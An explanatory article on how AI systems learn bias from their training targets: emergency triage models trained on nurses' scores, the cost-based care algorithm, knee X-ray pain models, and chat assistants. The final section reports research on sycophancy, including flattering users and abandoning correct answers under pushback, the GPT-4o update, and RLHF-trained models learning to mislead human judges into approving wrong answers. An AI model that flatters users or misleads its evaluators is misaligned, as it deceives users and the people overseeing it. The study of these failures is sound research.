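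After adjusting for vital signs, other illnesses and the hospital, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients were 18.5 percent more likely than white patients to be under-triaged and 4.6 percent more likely to be over-triaged. Black men were 41 percent more likely to be under-triaged than white women. Patients aged 80 or over were about a third less likely to be under-triaged than those under 30. Rates of under-triage also differed threefold between hospitals, so a model trained on one hospital's scores would learn that hospital's standard.

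Some mistakes followed a recognisable medical pattern. People taking insulin or similar diabetes drugs had a 30 percent higher risk of under-triage. In almost 12,000 visits, a patient assigned to level 3 later received concentrated glucose, which treats dangerously low blood sugar.

The rules use hindsight to assess nurses' scores. If a patient looked well on arrival and collapsed two hours later, the visit counts as an error, though perhaps no nurse could have avoided it. The rules also leave out pain and distress, which are hard to extract from electronic records. The nurses were using version 4 of the index. Version 5, from 2023, has a handbook that discusses how bias can distort scores, but the study can't show whether that has helped.

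Triage of children shows a similar racial pattern. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* covers emergency visits by children with mental or behavioural symptoms. Staff over-triaged more than half of these visits and under-triaged about one in twelve. Under-triage was more likely for Black, Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients.

### Perfect agreement with the nurses

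Suppose 100 patients arrive and 10 are urgent. The nurses flag 7 of the 10 and raise no false alarms. The 3 they miss are all diabetics whose blood sugar is falling but who only seem tired, and nurses in this hospital regularly mistake such patients for non-urgent cases.

| | Urgent patients found | Agreement with nurses | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 7 of 10 | | 97% |
| Model that reproduces every score | 7 of 10 | 100% | 97% |
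| Model that finds every urgent patient | 10 of 10 | 97% | 100% |

The model that copies the nurses' scores agrees with them perfectly and misses the same three patients they missed. The better model catches those patients, so it appears to make three errors when it is tested against the nurses' scores. A fair hiring model also appears to make errors when an employer tests it against biased past decisions.

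If nurses instead missed a random 30 percent of every kind of urgent patient, a model that always picks the most likely score would find all ten, much as the chess models avoided individual players' blunders.

Researchers still often judge AI triage systems by how closely they agree with nurses. In 2024 the University of California, San Francisco announced that AI was as good as a physician at deciding which patients to see first. Berthold (2024), in *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?*, explains that the researchers compared a language model's assessments with the ESI scores in 251,000 records. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cautions that the scores in MIMIC-IV, an American hospital database used in many triage studies, are nurses' initial assessments, which are prone to mistakes.

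### A model trained on nurses' scores

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, deliberately built a model that copied triage nurses so they could study the nurses' scoring. Using more than 140,000 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital, they trained a language model, Mistral NeMo 12B, to predict the urgency score nurses had recorded. The model's agreement with the nurses was 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In published studies, agreement between human experts ranges from 0.61 to 0.81.

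The researchers then had a second model rewrite each patient's record with the sex reversed and everything else unchanged. Out of 1,000 pairs, the trained model gave both versions the same score in about 916. It rated the female version less urgent in about 48 pairs and the male version less urgent in about 37, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. On MIMIC-IV, the difference was 2.2 points.

The model seems to have inherited this flaw from the nurses' scores, since the gap was strongest in records from female nurses and close to zero in records from male nurses. When the team deleted all signs of sex from the MIMIC-IV records and retrained the model, the difference between men's and women's average scores almost vanished, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly.

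It is harder to say whether the nurses were wrong. In California, women were 19 percent less likely than men to be under-triaged. If men turn out to be gravely ill more often than women with the same notes, rating them slightly more urgent could be correct. Guerra-Adames and colleagues answer that each pair has identical notes, so differences in how ill men and women are on arrival cannot explain the gap. But nurses also see the patient, and the model may be using sex as a substitute for signs that nobody wrote down. Only data on patients' outcomes could settle this, and the study did not use any. The researchers call the effect small, about a hundredth of a triage level on average in Bordeaux, and do not claim that it harmed anyone.

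### Models trained on what happened next

Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician at Johns Hopkins University who warned in ED Management about training on biased decisions, is among the researchers who have worked on the alternative, a model that learns from outcomes. It works like this:

1. Engineers collect what the hospital knew about past patients on arrival, such as age, vital signs, symptoms and medical history.
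2. They record what happened later, for example whether the patient died, needed intensive care or was admitted to a ward.
3. They train the model to predict the probability of each outcome from the arrival data.
4. The hospital sets thresholds that turn these probabilities into a recommended level, which the nurse can accept or change.

In the 100-patient example, such a model could learn that tired diabetics often need urgent treatment, because their later treatment is in the record whatever the nurse decided.

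The clearest direct comparison between nurses and a model comes from a 2025 study by J. Nover and co-authors, as summarised by epocrates, a medical reference service. Nurses at several hospitals predicted during triage whether each patient would be admitted. They identified 64.8 percent of the patients who were admitted, and the model identified 70.8 percent. The model was also more accurate overall, at 85.4 percent against 81.6 percent, and adding the nurses' predictions did not improve it. Predicting admission helps hospitals find beds, but it is only part of triage, since many people who need a bed can safely wait for it.

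There is less evidence from hospitals that use outcome-based triage, especially on fairness. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025) examined equity after AI triage was introduced at several sites. Three of its seven authors, including Hinson, list the diagnostics company Beckman Coulter as an affiliation. A meta-analysis from October 2026, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, used that study to model the effects on different groups. It projected fewer missed critical illnesses among some racial and ethnic minorities and among patients with limited English, but cautioned that these results came from its assumptions, not from observed reductions in inequity. Across all patients, it projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits.

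Primary care has even less evidence. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four real-world studies that met its criteria. All four tested tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees, and none checked whether accuracy differed between social groups.

In a randomised trial, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) assigned 18,000 patients at a hospital in Istanbul to AI-supported triage with Infermedica, to the ESI or to the Manchester Triage System, another standard scale. Boğa reports that the odds of dying in the emergency department were 61 percent lower with the AI than with the Manchester system (95 percent confidence interval 53 to 68 percent).

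That interval is suspiciously narrow. With about 6,000 patients in each group, it implies roughly 500 deaths across both groups, or more than 4 percent of patients. In the Californian hospitals, only 1.3 percent of emergency patients went to intensive care. The trial also compared whole products, so it can't show whether learning from outcomes caused the benefit. Other hospitals would need to repeat the trial before anyone relied on the result.

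### What outcomes leave out

Outcomes such as hospital admission also depend on human decisions. Sax and colleagues cite research showing that emergency physicians can differ twofold in how often they admit patients. Say 100 insured and 100 uninsured patients are equally ill, and doctors admit 40 of the insured and 20 of the uninsured. A model trained on admissions will learn that the uninsured have half the need. Its training target now contains the doctor's bias instead of the nurse's. Cost can mislead a model in a similar way when it is used to measure health need.

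Good treatment can distort the record too. If a nurse recognises a severe infection and the patient gets antibiotics within minutes, that patient may never need intensive care. The record then shows a mild outcome, and a model trained on it may rate similar patients as less urgent. Counting critical treatments as well as bad outcomes, as the Californian rules do, reduces this problem. Death is the outcome least open to interpretation, but it is rare and still depends on the care a patient received.

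Nurses' measured error rates have the same problem. If doctors ordered fewer tests for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, the rules would count more Black patients as over-triaged even if the nurses had scored everyone correctly. Under-treatment would also hide some under-triage, so the true gap in missed emergencies could be larger than 18.5 percent.

### Language models and patients' social details

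General-purpose language models can give an urgency score without training on a hospital's records. In a *Nature Medicine* study published in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and co-authors tested whether a patient's social background changes the models' advice. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

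According to the summary of the findings in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, models given the same medical details more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

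The effect on urgency itself seems to have been small. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tested nine models available in September 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 500 cases. Across all nine models, the urgency score rose by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients. The Californian nurses were more likely to underrate Black patients, so the models were not simply repeating the nurses' error. Recommending a psychiatric assessment because a patient is gay looks more like a stereotype from the models' general training.

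Newer models still react to a patient's sex. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five, and all changed more than 5 percent of their scores when the patient's sex was switched. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 12 percent, and the changes put women at a disadvantage about twice as often as men. Nemotron-3-Super changed 43.8 percent, but its changes put men at a disadvantage only slightly more often than women, so an average gap would hide most of them, as it did with the hiring models.

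*EQUITRIAGE* also measures accuracy by agreement with human triage. Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate model by this measure, matched the human score exactly in 44.3 percent of cases. It assigned level 2 to 78 percent of the patients humans had rated level 1. This may well be a dangerous error, but nurses make a similar one. The Californian nurses assigned level 2 to 47 percent of the patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour. Without data on patient outcomes, there is no way to tell how often the model or the human was right.

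### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

Many people now ask a chatbot before they see a nurse. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the service, then running on GPT-5 mini in thinking mode, with 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each case had 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

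ChatGPT Health advised waiting for an appointment within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers (52 percent) about clear emergencies. That figure, which made headlines, rests on only two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis, each described with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, the chatbot missed none in 128 answers.

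The comments from friends and relatives affected the advice only in borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were both acceptable. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 answers with a comment, compared with 8 of 240 without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues present this as evidence that the chatbot gives less urgent advice when family or friends play down the symptoms.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. A relative's remark can clearly sway the chatbot, but it is less clear that reassurance often makes it underrate an emergency. Some of the comments were false alarms rather than reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Even if all 21 followed a comment, they make up at most 9 percent of the answers to cases that included one. Nearly all the shifted answers also stayed within the acceptable range. The study had no human baseline, and the same remark might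 sway a nurse.

When a patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a warning banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 answers if the case had no test results, but in none of 16 if it included normal blood tests. A clinician would be unlikely to withhold a helpline number because a blood test was normal, so this is probably a new flaw.

### How the question changes the result

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, and that the model is continuously updated, according to Pulse Today. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the first part of that reply. They gave the same 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format. For the four emergency cases, the results were:

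| Case description | Form of the answer | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, following the original instructions | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models being tested, also sorted the free-text answers into the four levels. Every label that counted as a miss was "within 24 to 48 hours", but the answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department immediately if, for example, a glucose reading was high. This advice does not fit any of the four levels. A doctor who reviewed a sample also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to an emergency department.

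These results weaken the 52 percent figure but do not show that the chatbots are safe. Each format produced new answers, so the models may really have given different advice in different formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself. They withdrew a claim from an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation restores the models' performance, after the larger test suggested the opposite. The patient could not answer questions from the chatbot in any of the formats, whereas a nurse would settle many of these cases by asking the patient a question.

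### Newer models and the human comparison

In psychiatric cases, chatbots mostly make the opposite error. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 112 invented cases. The chatbots got nearly half of all cases wrong, and 97 percent of those errors overstated the urgency. They under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 percent, and in each of these they still advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

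Nurses also tend to over-triage, which accounted for about 90 percent of the errors in the Californian study. Some of this is deliberate, because an unnecessary examination usually does less harm than a missed emergency. Clinicians also found the psychiatric cases hard. When two of them rated the same case, they agreed on the level only 63 percent of the time.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) tested more recent models on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The samples are small, but ChatGPT Health had done worst on asthma-like symptoms, and ChatGPT-5.5's 8 percent is far below the earlier 52 percent. The cases and scoring differed, so some of the drop may not be progress.

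None of these studies had nurses or doctors answer the same messages as the chatbots. OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians wrote answers to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians compared these with the model's answers and found that the model less often missed a warning sign or failed to refer someone to care.

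This is the right kind of comparison, though OpenAI ran it on its own product and the result covers health questions in general, not only emergencies. It also has the weakness of the 100-patient example, because physicians both help define a good answer and judge the result. If they share a blind spot for some kind of patient, they won't mark down a model that has the same one.

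## Two medical algorithms that changed when their training target changed

A triage model can learn from nurses' scores or from what later happened to the patients. To find out how much this choice matters, researchers have to change only the training target. One American study did this with software that selects patients for extra care, and another did nearly the same with knee X-rays.

### Patients ranked by cost

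Many American health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so the systems use algorithms to decide who needs one most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these at a large academic hospital. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015.

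The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Black and white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

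Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that spending was lower because poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, many Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. The algorithm therefore inherited its flaw from many separate decisions by patients and doctors, because it treated lower spending as a lower need for care.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a correction by swapping healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The higher figure came from the simulation, not from a retrained algorithm. The swaps relied on illnesses from the year the algorithm was meant to predict, which nobody could have known in advance.

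### Three targets, one set of records

Obermeyer and colleagues then ran a better test of the target. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

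| Training target | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients also accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the programme is supposed to save money. But these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and the patients selected by the two models accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs.

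The doctors who reviewed the rankings corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking people at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the algorithm's inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

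The hospital's records are confidential, but the researchers released synthetic data that imitate them. Others have used these data to repeat the comparison. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) found in *Multi-Target Multiplicity* that switching among the same three targets changed the share of costs or illnesses captured by less than 5 percentage points, but changed the Black share of the top group by more than 10.

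*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that differed only in their target, which was cost for one and illness for the other. The cost model underestimated Black patients' illnesses by about 0.6 conditions more than white patients'. In the illness model, this gap shrank to 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's illnesses by 0.73 conditions more than men's. The illness model did not show this second gap, which a check on race alone would have missed. Both re-analyses use data modelled on one hospital, so they confirm the original result but don't show how far it applies elsewhere.

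### Knee pain that the standard grade misses

In 2021 Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and three colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* that questioned a different training target, the grade radiologists give to knee arthritis. Radiologists grade it from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Either the extra pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade misses something inside it.

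Pierson's team used data on 4,172 Americans who had arthritis of the knee or a high risk of it. The patients had given X-rays and answered questions about their pain at up to five visits. The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays, mainly to predict the pain score the patient had reported for that knee, from 0 (worst) to 100. They tested it on 1,295 other patients by fitting

pain score = a + g × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + c × severity,

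where g is the difference in pain between Black and other patients whose knees look equally bad. They did this once with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction.

| Severity measure | Remaining gap in pain | Share of the gap explained (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% (3–16%) |
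| Network trained on reported pain | 6.1 points | 43% (33–56%) |

So the X-rays contained signs of pain that the grade leaves out, and those signs were more common in Black patients' knees. Individual radiologists need not have been prejudiced, because anyone who correctly applies a scale that omits the signs will miss them.

This comparison is less clean than the one between cost and illness because it compares a network with radiologists. But the team also trained a network of the same design to predict the grade. Its predictions accounted for 87 percent of the variation in radiologists' grades, so it would presumably have missed most of the same signs.

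The network predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients alone and among the others alone, which is evidence against another worry, that it recognised a patient's race from the image and guessed more pain for Black patients. Adjusting for weight, age, past injuries and other factors only modestly weakened the link between its predictions and pain. The patients in the training data mattered as well as the target. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large mixed groups.

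The grade can affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. In a simulation, the team counted a knee as potentially eligible for surgery if it had both severe pain and severe arthritis. Replacing the grade with the network's score, while classing the same number of knees as severe, raised the share of Black patients' knees that were potentially eligible from 11 to 22 percent. No one knows whether those patients would benefit from surgery, or which features of the images the network uses. The network's score explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain among all patients, compared with 10 percent for the grade.

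Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that when a blood-cancer diagnosis model scores high accuracy against experts' labels, this shows that its diagnoses match a professional standard, which the profession may later revise.

### How to compare training targets

The two studies suggest a procedure that other developers could follow:

1. List the outcomes that the system could reasonably predict.
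2. For each one, ask which human decisions shaped the record.
3. Train a model on at least two of them, with the same inputs and the same people.
4. Find the people whom the models rank differently, and check them against evidence that none of the models used as a target.

For the two medical cases, the second step might produce a list like this:

| Candidate target | Human decisions behind it |
|---|---|
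| Total cost | Whether the patient sought care, what doctors ordered, what the hospital charged |
| Avoidable cost | Whether the patient went to an emergency department, whether a doctor admitted them |
| Chronic conditions | Whether a doctor tested for the illness and recorded it |
| Radiologist's grade | Which signs the scale counts, how the radiologist read the image |
| Reported pain | How the patient understood and answered the questions |

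In the fourth step, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's risk scores with laboratory results and vital signs. At the same risk score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients, which suggests the algorithm was underrating their needs. The same procedure would suit content moderation, where asking annotators what a post contains produces a different training target from asking whether it breaks the rule.

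Some decisions stay the same under any reasonable choice of target. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call these cases stable, and suggest that an organisation should think harder about its choice of model if few of the people selected are stable cases. They also show how to combine targets by weighting each model's prediction. When they searched for the weights that put the most Black patients in the top 3 percent, they found 0.05 for total cost, 0 for avoidable cost and 0.95 for chronic conditions. Maximising one group's share is only one possible goal, and a different goal would give different weights.

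A first comparison of targets can use little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool called AEquity, which its developers tested on the same three targets with 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased target.

A developer who has to keep a biased target can still reconsider the inputs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares a cost model with 150 inputs to one with 128 that leaves out past spending and demographics. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because the same barriers to care persist from year to year.

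### Illness counts and pain scores are human records too

Illness counts, like hospital admissions in triage, depend on doctors' decisions. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can be wrong. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that their audit could not detect bias in the recorded illnesses, because they treated those records as correct. Laboratory results are harder to distort, though someone still has to order the test. Pain scores depend on how people describe their pain, which may differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the knee.

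As in triage, even an accurate record of outcomes reflects the treatment patients received. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, although doctors deciding whom to admit wanted to know each patient's risk if everyone got the same care. Similarly, the ideal target for the care programmes would be how much a patient gains from joining, but health systems assume that the neediest gain the most.

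Data for better targets can also be slow or expensive to collect. Insurers already hold cost data on every member, but Pierson's team relied on a publicly funded project that had followed its patients for four years. Both studies were retrospective, and no patient received different care. They show who would have ranked higher under another target, but not whether anyone's health would have improved.

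### What has changed since 2019

According to the 2019 paper, the algorithm's maker aimed to include the improvements in a future version. Obermeyer later said that he and the company had created the revised version, and that work with other partners, inside and outside healthcare, had produced similar results, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*. It remains unclear whether hospitals ever used the revised version.

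Eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, which also noted that the paper did not name the algorithm or its developer. Optum, a health services company, issued a statement defending the value of data and analytics to clinicians, Healthcare Finance News reports.

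New York State opened an investigation into one major health system's use of the algorithm. The researchers' centre at the University of Chicago began helping health systems check their software, and published a free guide to listing algorithms, testing them, and retraining or suspending the biased ones. Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* describes this work and strong industry interest, but does not name a health system that replaced a cost target.

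The vendor Milliman, however, tested two of its own models that predict risk for Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and found no indication of racial bias. How much such a result means depends on what the scores are compared with, because the algorithm in the 2019 study also looked fair when the researchers compared its scores with costs.

Medicare still pays Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurers that cover many of its members, based on spending (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Predicting cost makes more sense there because the government is paying for care. But if a group has received too little care in the past, the formula pays insurers less for covering its members. Researchers tested two remedies on claims from 4.3 million people. One builds fair spending targets for racial and ethnic groups into the formula, and the other adjusts the payments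 afterwards. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* argues that such changes need not make the predictions less accurate overall.

Nobody seems to know how many health systems still rank patients by cost. In California, the California Health Care Foundation found no consistent oversight or inventory even for clinical algorithms that openly use race, and those should be easier to spot than a cost target inside a vendor's product.

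## Chat assistants that learned flattery from human ratings

A hospital can replace a biased training target with laboratory results or patients' own reports of pain. Developers of chat assistants often have no such record, because nobody writes down whether advice turned out well. They train their models partly on people's ratings of the answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The resulting behavior, which researchers call sycophancy, includes flattering users, repeating their mistakes, and dropping a correct answer when they object.

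### A promise that is mostly implied

The case for deploying AI to avoid a human flaw is weaker for chat assistants than for driving or hiring systems. Software has no friendship to lose, so it could in principle give more candid advice than a friend, who may take your side to keep the peace. But the documented claims are general, such as the promise that AI will rid decisions of bias, which Marin-Llobet and colleagues do not attribute to any particular company. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but this is a design goal, not a claim that the models are more candid than people.

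The expectation of impartiality is easier to find among users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed personal conflicts with an AI adviser. Some called it "objective", "fair" or "free from bias" even though the researchers had instructed it to take the user's side. Participants rated flattering and unflattering answers as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026). Many people could be affected, since Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Americans under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice.

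### What raters preferred

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. Accuracy also fell when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, by as much as 27 percent for Llama 2.

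All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful of two answers. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen when the others were equal. The model correctly predicted the raters' choice in 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as good as a large reward model trained on the same data.

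Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response a rater chose. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored possible replies to a user who stated one of them. It gave a persuasive reply that agreed with the user a higher score than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the most difficult misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45 percent of the time.

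Human raters also usually preferred the correction with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the users who held the false belief, and they could not look anything up, so some probably could not tell which reply was true. The test was deliberately tough, because the replies that agreed with the false belief were the best of 4,096 attempts.

Optimising answers for these preferences had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers, the assistant adopted fewer of the user's mistakes. During the preference training that produced Claude 2, however, the model gave more biased praise and repeated users' mistakes more often. If raters favour both truth and agreement, optimising for their preferences can increase either one.

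### How 55 percent becomes 88 percent

Even a slight taste for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose raters compare two equally good answers and choose the more agreeable one 55 percent of the time. The standard reward model, known as Bradley–Terry, assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A)).

To match the raters, it has to give the agreeable answer a reward advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Preference training then searches for the model that maximises

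average reward − b × distance from the original model,

where b sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. The solution multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.20/b). With b at 0.1, that is about 7.4. If both answers were equally likely before training, the agreeable one now appears 7.4 / (7.4 + 1), or 88 percent, of the time.

| b | Odds multiplied by | Agreeable answers, if 50% before | Agreeable answers, if 10% before |
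|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

The model, like the car that rolls through every stop sign, turns a tendency into something close to a rule. But the model's exaggeration is in the probabilities themselves, so it remains even if the software picks answers at random in proportion to them.

The calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in agreeableness, that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, and that training finds the best possible solution. Real training only approximates the last two conditions. If the answers also differ in other ways, the result can reverse. For example, if the user is wrong and raters choose the correction 60 percent of the time, training with b at 0.1 reduces the agreeable answer's share from 50 percent to less than 2 percent.

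The effect of training therefore depends on the question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and measured how often agreeing replies earn higher rewards. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. For each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models.

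On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. For those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and picking from more answers increased it further. For the other questions, picking the top answer made sycophancy less common. This helps explain the mixed results in the earlier study.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

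On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

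The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish measurements of each change's effect.

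Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. Its other tests looked good, and a trial suggested that users liked the new version. The company trusted the users over the testers and later called that the wrong decision.

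The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that had probably helped cause it. Testing a triage model against nurses' scores is similarly unlikely to reveal flaws the model learned from such scores. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Thumbs-up ratings may be especially risky because they come from the person who asked the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a user who holds a misconception will tend to prefer answers that share it, while an independent rater may not. They did not test this.

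### More convincing but no more correct

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they miss the mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Judges had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to check it. The judges saw answers from before and after preference training without knowing which was which.

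| Task and source of the reward | Increase in judges' approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
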